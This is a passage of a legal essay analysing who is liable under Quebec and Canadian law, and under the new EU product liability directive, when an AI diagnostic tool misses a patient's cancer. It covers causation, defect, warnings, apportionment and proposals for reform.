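On statistics alone, a patient can prove causation only if the tool's true miss rate is more than twice the rate the company stated. The defect more likely than not explains her result at 10 misses per 100 but not at 5, even though a tool that misses 5 still performs much worse than the company claimed. Evidence about her own scan could prove causation even at the lower rate, for example if a corrected version of the software flagged the nodule that the original missed.

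The tool's true miss rate is also hard to establish. Suppose a clinic has used the tool on 20 patients with cancer and it missed 2, or 10%. A tool with a true miss rate of 3% would still miss at least 2 of 20 about 12% of the time. If it missed 10 of 100, the chance that a tool with a 3% rate would do at least that badly is below one in a thousand. Ms. Lafrance has only her own case, though a hospital network might have 100 on file.

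An accurate average error rate can also hide a defect. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 cancers are in nodules under five millimetres, and the tool misses 20 of those and 10 of the other 900. The overall rate is still 3%, as promised, but the tool misses one in five cancers of the kind Ms. Lafrance may have had. If the company knew this and published only the average, she could argue that it gave insufficient information about the danger. This seems to me the most likely way for a tool to meet its stated error rate and still be defective.

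### Whose expectations count

Ms. Lafrance bears the risk when Dr. Knapp uses the tool. He may have read the manual, but she may not know that software was involved. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues refer to patients' expectations in one place and a normal user's expectations in another, but they don't say whether the user is the physician.

The Civil Code can be read either way on whether the physician's involvement protects the company. Article 1469 defines a safety defect by what "a person" may expect in all the circumstances, which could include the fact that a trained professional reads the result. Under article 1473, however, the manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that "the victim" knew of the defect, could have found out about it, or could have predicted the harm. The victim is Ms. Lafrance, so a warning in Dr. Knapp's manual does not by itself give the company that defence.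 Common law courts give the physician a larger role. Under the learned intermediary rule, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Hollis v. Dow Corning* (1995), the maker of a medical product can usually meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their physicians.

The best reading is probably that a patient may expect a diagnostic tool to be as safe as a properly informed physician would expect. That standard would not be higher if she believed software to be infallible, or lower if the company kept facts from her physician.

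### Warnings, waivers and unknown defects

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues doubt that a company could reduce its liability by printing "results may be inaccurate" on every report to lower everyone's expectations, because the standard is objective. The notice would also fail as a waiver. Under article 1474, nobody can exclude or limit liability for bodily injury, and under article 1476, a notice cannot limit liability to third persons, though it may warn of a danger.

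A specific warning is more useful to the company because it changes what a careful physician does. A warning that the AI misses one in five cancers in nodules under five millimetres would give Dr. Knapp reason to order another scan. Complying with regulations does not guarantee that a warning is good enough. Fasken cites a 2019 Quebec Court of Appeal ruling against tobacco companies, under which a manufacturer that meets official standards must still disclose the hazard accurately, comprehensibly and completely.

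The company would respond to the hospital's contractual claim by pointing to a clause that caps its liability. In Quebec, articles 1732 and 1733 restrict such clauses. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *ABB* that a manufacturer is presumed to know of its product's defects and cannot rely on the clause unless it rebuts that presumption, even against an expert buyer. In the common law provinces, a clause between two businesses is valid in principle. An Ontario hospital could therefore be bound by a cap that a Quebec hospital could defeat.

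In Quebec, the company's only remaining option may be the development-risk defence. To use it, the company must also prove that it gave proper information once it learned of the defect (article 1473). This defence is hard to combine with the argument from known error, because a company cannot claim both that everyone expected a weakness and that nobody could have discovered it. It better suits an unforeseen failure, such as poor results on images from a new type of scanner. Even then, Fasken expects courts to examine how thoroughly the developer tested the system before and after release.

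### Dividing the bill

Suppose Dr. Knapp was careless and the tool was defective, and a court awards Ms. Lafrance $400,000, holding him 30% responsible and the company 70%. She could collect the full amount from him, and he could then recover $280,000 from the company. If the company were bankrupt, he or his insurer would bear the loss.

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues call this solidary liability in Quebec, but the Code's wording does not quite fit. Article 1526 makes wrongdoers solidarily liable where the obligation is extra-contractual, and Dr. Knapp's obligation to his patient usually comes from a contract. The patient can probably still collect the full amount from one defendant under *in solidum* liability, a related concept that Quebec courts recognize.

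A case about electric heaters suggests how a court might divide liability between an AI company and a hospital. According to Mondaq's *Product liability in Quebec*, the Court of Appeal assigned 80% of the liability to the maker of a defective heating element, which had been slow to disclose the fault, and 20% to manufacturers that used the element and did not act promptly after learning of the problem. A hospital that kept using a diagnostic tool after its staff had reported missed cancers would be in a similar position to those manufacturers.

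The AI company may have its own suppliers, including whoever provided the training data. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues do not discuss data suppliers. Lavery's *Smart product liability* (2023) describes a case in which the maker of an air exchanger remained liable even though the defect came from a subcontractor's motor. By the same logic, an AI company could not avoid liability to Ms. Lafrance by blaming its data supplier.

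### Boby, the home robot

The working paper's second example involves rules that do not arise in the Lafrance case. Mr. Bloom bought Boby, the companion robot that broke his leg, directly from its manufacturer. As a consumer, he can use Quebec's Consumer Protection Act, which prevents the company from raising the development-risk defence, that the defect was undiscoverable. If Boby had fallen on his visiting friend, Ms. Jones, the company could raise that defence because she has no contract with it, and she could be denied the compensation Mr. Bloom could get for the same defect.

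Ms. Jones could also try article 1465, which makes the custodian of a thing liable for its "autonomous act" unless he proves he was not at fault. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues consider AI a perfect example of such an act. But *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, an article in a Quebec intellectual property journal, says the rule seems poorly suited to machines that learn and behave unpredictably.

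Custody is harder to determine. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues would normally treat the owner as custodian, so Ms. Jones would be suing her friend, but they accept that the company might be custodian if it kept effective control through maintenance and updates. Lavery separates control of the product during use from control of the algorithm, and thinks either custodian could be liable for its own fault. Lavery's distinction suits modern software better, since a developer may change a robot's behaviour without the owner's involvement. Whoever the custodian is, the system's complexity makes it easier for them to prove that a careful person could not have foreseen the accident.

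Article 1465 would be of little help to Ms. Lafrance. Fasken explains that it applies only when there is no direct human intervention, and Dr. Knapp intervened between the software's output and the decision not to investigate further.

### Proving a defect under the new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several questions that Quebec law leaves open. Its definition of a product expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on 9 December outside both the new directive and the old one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

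Under the directive, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so a single wrong diagnosis would not prove a defect in Europe either. But courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The directive also keeps the development-risk defence, although member states may restrict it. This defence depends on what was discoverable for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that keeps updating its model cannot rely only on what scientists knew at launch.

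The largest difference concerns evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and error logs. If the company does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. Even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

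These rules would matter more to Ms. Lafrance than the definition of a defect. She could use the company's records to find out whether the tool missed 3 or 10 of every 100 cancers, and how it performed on nodules as small as hers. She could seek documents and call experts in Quebec too, but the Code's rules on safety defects give her no comparable presumption if the model's workings remain unclear.

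## Whether existing law is enough, and how the article was received

When Bourassa Forcier and colleagues call existing law "sufficient, in most cases", they mean that it is predictable, not that it compensates patients well. If a company knows that injured patients can rarely prove a defect, it can assess its responsibility very accurately, because it can expect to pay almost nothing. Weak protection for Ms. Lafrance is therefore consistent with the thesis, and might even make outcomes easier to predict.

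In the working paper's conclusion, the authors set a harder test, writing that before designing a special regime for AI, one must ask whether existing law protects victims without discouraging new technology. They think Quebec's law seems to pass because it combines strict liability for safety defects with the development-risk defence. They suggest that common law jurisdictions might borrow from Quebec, or from the European law that inspired Quebec's rules. This advice makes sense only if victims in the other nine provinces have too little protection, and the authors say that the common law protects them less. Their claim about protecting victims therefore covers only Quebec, unlike their claim about predictability, which covers all of Canada.

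The balance is doubtful even in Quebec. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina concede that victims are "most vulnerable" when deep learning causes the harm, because the development-risk defence might succeed in those cases, and Dr. Knapp's tool uses deep learning. The defence also does little to reduce the uncertainty about liability that they say is holding back physicians in particular, because it is for manufacturers and others who supply the product. If the company uses the defence to escape liability, a careless Dr. Knapp can no longer share the damages with it.

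### What reform would change

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues mention three alternatives: strict liability specifically for AI makers, compulsory insurance for them, and no-fault compensation, which pays injured people regardless of who was to blame. They call the proposals appealing but do not work out what each would do for a patient like Ms. Lafrance. The table compares her position against the company under present law and under two possible reforms.

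| Regime | What Ms. Lafrance would have to prove | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (common law provinces) | The company's carelessness caused her injury | The company |
| Quebec's present rules | A safety defect caused her injury; the company could still raise the development-risk defence | The company |
| Strict liability for AI makers, without that defence | A defect caused her injury | The company or its insurer |
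| No-fault compensation | The missed diagnosis, and not the cancer alone, caused her injury | A compensation fund |

In Quebec, strict liability for AI makers would change little except to remove the defence. It would change more in Ontario or British Columbia, where patients would no longer have to prove carelessness. It would not help a patient in any of these provinces if the tool had performed exactly as promised, because there would be no defect. A no-fault scheme could cover that case, but it might still pay nothing for the death of a patient whose chance of survival had been 45%, unless it relaxed the usual test for causation.

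Compulsory insurance ensures that money is available once a court has found the company liable, but it does not itself make the company liable. It would protect Dr. Knapp from having to pay a bankrupt company's share.

Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina object to reform mainly because it takes too long. Quebec scholars proposed no-fault compensation for medical accidents in the 2000s, and the province never adopted it, although it created narrow schemes for injuries from vaccines and tainted blood. The Collège des médecins, which regulates Quebec's physicians, called for a no-fault scheme in September 2019, but Bourassa Forcier and colleagues saw no sign that the legislature was ready. Sarabdeen reports that Ontario's Law Reform Commission recommended strict liability for defective products even earlier, in 1979, and that claimants in the common law provinces still rely mainly on negligence.

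Slow reform gives hospitals and companies a good reason to plan around existing law, but it doesn't show that the law is good enough. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that victims must rely on existing rules for now, "hoping that the courts will find ways to adapt" them.

In the meantime, Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina propose international guidelines on good AI design and manufacture, modelled on existing guidelines for making drugs and running clinical trials. Soon afterwards, in 2021, Health Canada and its American and British counterparts published something similar, a set of ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Régis, Beetz and colleagues (2022) describe these principles in *Aspects juridiques de l'IA en santé*, a report for Quebec's health ministry. An expert witness could use such principles to show what a careful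 developer does. But Régis and colleagues warn that the growing number of binding and voluntary standards may leave people unsure which practices to follow.

### Whether legal uncertainty slows adoption

Bourassa Forcier and colleagues write that legal uncertainty "seems to have a chilling effect" on the use of AI in health care. They offer no data for this, such as a survey of physicians or a comparison of adoption under different liability rules.

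Later writers repeated this plausible hypothesis without testing it. Jassar and colleagues write that uncertainty "risks serving as a chill". Da Silva, Flood and Herder write in *Regulation of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2022) that the risk of liability "could chill" uptake. They cite Stedman and Brudno's *Trust, Tort Law and The Integration of Black Box Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which discusses the chilling effect that negligence law "might" have.

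There is better evidence that physicians received cautious advice. In 2019 the MPL Association, which represents medical liability insurers, published an article that called caution about adopting AI "prudent" while regulation remained uncertain. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which defends physicians against negligence claims, recommended "a measured approach to adoption" in *The emergence of AI in healthcare* (2019, revised May 2023). Neither source shows how many physicians followed the advice.

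Lack of money may explain slow adoption at least as well as unclear liability rules do, and clearer rules would not help a rural hospital pay for a diagnostic tool. Stedman and Brudno write that Canadian work on medical AI is concentrated in large city hospitals with the most donor money and the best data infrastructure, because publicly funded hospitals generally lack discretionary funds for such projects.

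Legal uncertainty has not stopped every kind of AI either. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a federally funded programme gave 10,000 primary care clinicians licences for AI scribes, which draft notes of consultations. However, a licence does not prove regular use. Even widespread use would be weak evidence of whether liability deters physicians from using AI for diagnosis, because a clinician can correct a scribe's bad note before signing it.

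The chilling-effect claim is also hard to reconcile with the article's thesis. If the law already lets users assess their responsibility in most cases, it is not obvious why legal uncertainty should hold them back. The best explanation is that physicians do not know the law. Régis and colleagues support this by citing a 2022 doctoral thesis by Marie-Andrée Girard for the view that health professionals often misunderstand their legal obligations. If that is the cause, an explanation written for physicians, such as the one in the *Dalhousie Medical Journal*, is a sensible remedy and requires fewer resources than a new statute.

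Some hesitation is also desirable. Ms. Lafrance would have been better off if fear of a lawsuit had made Dr. Knapp order another scan.

### Writers who are less confident in existing law

The article seems to have drawn no published reply in English. Neither Jassar and colleagues nor Régis and colleagues cite it, though both wrote about the same question within two years. Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina returned to the subject in their 2022 piece on home-assistance tools, and Khoury contributed a commentary on liability to a case study of digital twins by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The writers below address the same problem independently.

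Stedman and Brudno make the most serious case against relying on existing law. A physician must exercise clinical judgment and be able to justify it. They quote Justice Gilmore of Ontario, who held in *Campbell v. Roberts* that clinical judgment "is not guesswork based on incomplete information". But nobody can follow the reasoning of a black-box tool, so a physician can ask whether she would have reached the same answer but cannot compare her analysis with the software's. Stedman and Brudno conclude that the current standard of care seems to require the impossible of physicians who use such tools.

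Bourassa Forcier and colleagues can reasonably answer that a demanding rule can still be predictable. Stedman and Brudno themselves expect that a court would probably find against a physician who set aside her own assessment and trusted the tool. This is close to Bourassa Forcier and colleagues' view of Dr. Knapp. The two groups disagree less about what a court would do than about whether physicians can work under such a rule.

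This answer is weaker when a well-validated tool contradicts a careful physician. Suppose the software has outperformed specialists in trials and recommends a biopsy that she considers unnecessary. If she follows the recommendation and the biopsy injures the patient, she must justify relying on reasoning she could not check, and if she rejects it and the patient has cancer, she must justify ignoring a more accurate tool. Stedman and Brudno list both problems among the questions courts have yet to answer, and treating the tool as a colleague resolves neither.

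Bourassa Forcier, Khoury and Vézina would prefer regulators to test black-box tools so that physicians could rely on them much as they rely on approved drugs. Failing that, they suggest a statute to shield physicians who follow agreed standards. This would make adoption easier, but a patient like Ms. Lafrance would lose her claim against a physician who had met those standards, and outside Quebec she would be left with a negligence claim against the company. Their other suggestion, that hospitals indemnify physicians who use approved tools, is better for her because it changes who pays without removing her right to sue.

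Stedman and Brudno also identify a possible claim that the working paper omits. Under the learned intermediary rule, once a manufacturer has warned a physician, the physician must tell the patient about the material risks. Ms. Lafrance might therefore argue that Dr. Knapp should have told her that he was relying on software and that it could miss cancers. She would still have to show that the warning would have changed what happened, for example by leading her to insist on another scan.

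In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, a McGill master's thesis, Lang (2022) examines the black-box problem through an invented case. A cardiologist uses a heart-imaging system that nobody can explain, and the patient dies. The estate argues that no prudent physician would use an unknowable device. The cardiologist replies that many colleagues use it and that Health Canada approved it. Lang thinks it is unclear who should win under either civil law or common law, which directly challenges the claim that users can assess their responsibility.

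However, Lang also gives the best reply, which resembles the drug comparison Berz considered. Physicians have prescribed acetaminophen for generations without fully understanding how it works, and a court could similarly judge the imaging system by its test results. Lang accepts that the law will probably adapt, but expects AI to spread so widely through medicine that the problem is worth addressing now.

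This comparison is less helpful for proving causation. Régis and colleagues point out that if nobody can tell why a tool gave a wrong answer, it may be impossible to say whether the fault lay in the software or in the physician's use of it. Joint liability does not help Ms. Lafrance if she can prove that something went wrong but cannot trace it to either one.

The disagreement with Jassar and colleagues is smaller. They say that traditional legal principles have limits when software acts more independently or gives answers that a physician cannot verify, and they use lung nodules as their example. They cite a 2018 announcement that Health Canada had cleared a product called RevealAI-Lung, which makes Dr. Knapp's tool plausible. Yet their immediate remedy is guidance from professional bodies, which would work through existing law because courts already look to accepted practice when defining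 the standard of care.

The CMPA's advice also fits within existing law. In guidance that Stedman and Brudno quote, the CMPA tells physicians to ask whether anyone has rigorously tested a tool's accuracy, consistency and reliability, and to treat endorsement by a reputable body as only one factor. These are ordinary questions about reasonable care, but they are hard for a busy family physician to answer, so the advice clarifies the duty without making it much easier to fulfil.

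Because fault in AI is so hard to prove, Sarabdeen recommends record-keeping, disclosure of evidence and a presumption of liability for complex systems. Bourassa Forcier and colleagues could reply that Quebec already lets patients sue a manufacturer without proving fault, and that they invited the other provinces to learn from it. They could add that common law courts sometimes interpret negligence broadly. According to Sarabdeen, the court in *Farro v. Nutone*, where a fan overheated and caused a fire, tied the defect to negligence without explaining what care the maker had failed to take.

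This reply is more convincing for fans than for diagnostic software. A fan that catches fire is plainly defective, but a missed cancer does not prove that the software is defective. Sarabdeen's proposals would therefore help patients even in Quebec.

### Courts, governments and regulators since 2020

Canadian courts have barely tested the article's argument. Régis and colleagues searched three legal databases on 3 February 2022 and found no Quebec or Canadian decision on AI in health care. Canadian Lawyer's *Part 1*, the companion to the 2025 article featuring the malpractice lawyer Jan Marin, reported no landmark ruling that divided liability in a malpractice case involving AI. In November 2025, Thiyagaratnam's thesis, *Using Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Healthcare*, still found so few cases on clinical AI that it relied on related disputes, including one about data practices at the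 health app company Flo Health.

Parties may settle, and patients may never learn that software contributed to a diagnosis, so the lack of rulings does not show that the tools are harmless or that the law is clear.

Parliament has not replaced the old rules either. The proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 federal election, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence in Canadian healthcare*. Sarabdeen, writing in June 2026, describes no federal statute replacing it. She wants any successor to cover public bodies and give injured people a remedy, but warns that the failed bill covered matters outside federal power. The bill's failure changes little for Ms. Lafrance, whose claims depend on provincial private law.

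Provincial governments have done more, mainly by regulating how public bodies use AI. Ontario's Bill 194 requires public bodies, including hospitals, to be accountable and transparent in their use of AI and to manage its risks, and a Quebec ministry has issued guidelines on responsible use. As Sarabdeen describes them, neither measure creates a new right to compensation, but a hospital's failure to follow such rules could help a patient argue that the hospital was careless.

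A 2021 Quebec privacy reform might help patients find out that software was involved in their care. It requires a public body to tell people when it bases a decision exclusively on automated processing. Régis and colleagues think this could cover a clinical decision that follows directly from a tool's result, but not one in which a human plays a significant part. On that reading, patients would be entitled to notice when a public hospital's staff defer completely to software, so the reform could expose the kind of reliance that Bourassa Forcier and colleagues criticise.

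Da Silva and colleagues explain that Health Canada can regulate only devices that someone sells, apart from some used in research, so a hospital that builds a diagnostic tool for its own patients may avoid federal review. Stedman and Brudno expect hospitals that build and test their own tools, and indemnify the physicians who use them, to lead in adopting black-box AI. If both are right, some of the first black-box tools in Canadian clinics will lack the independent testing that would best help a physician show that relying on them was reasonable.
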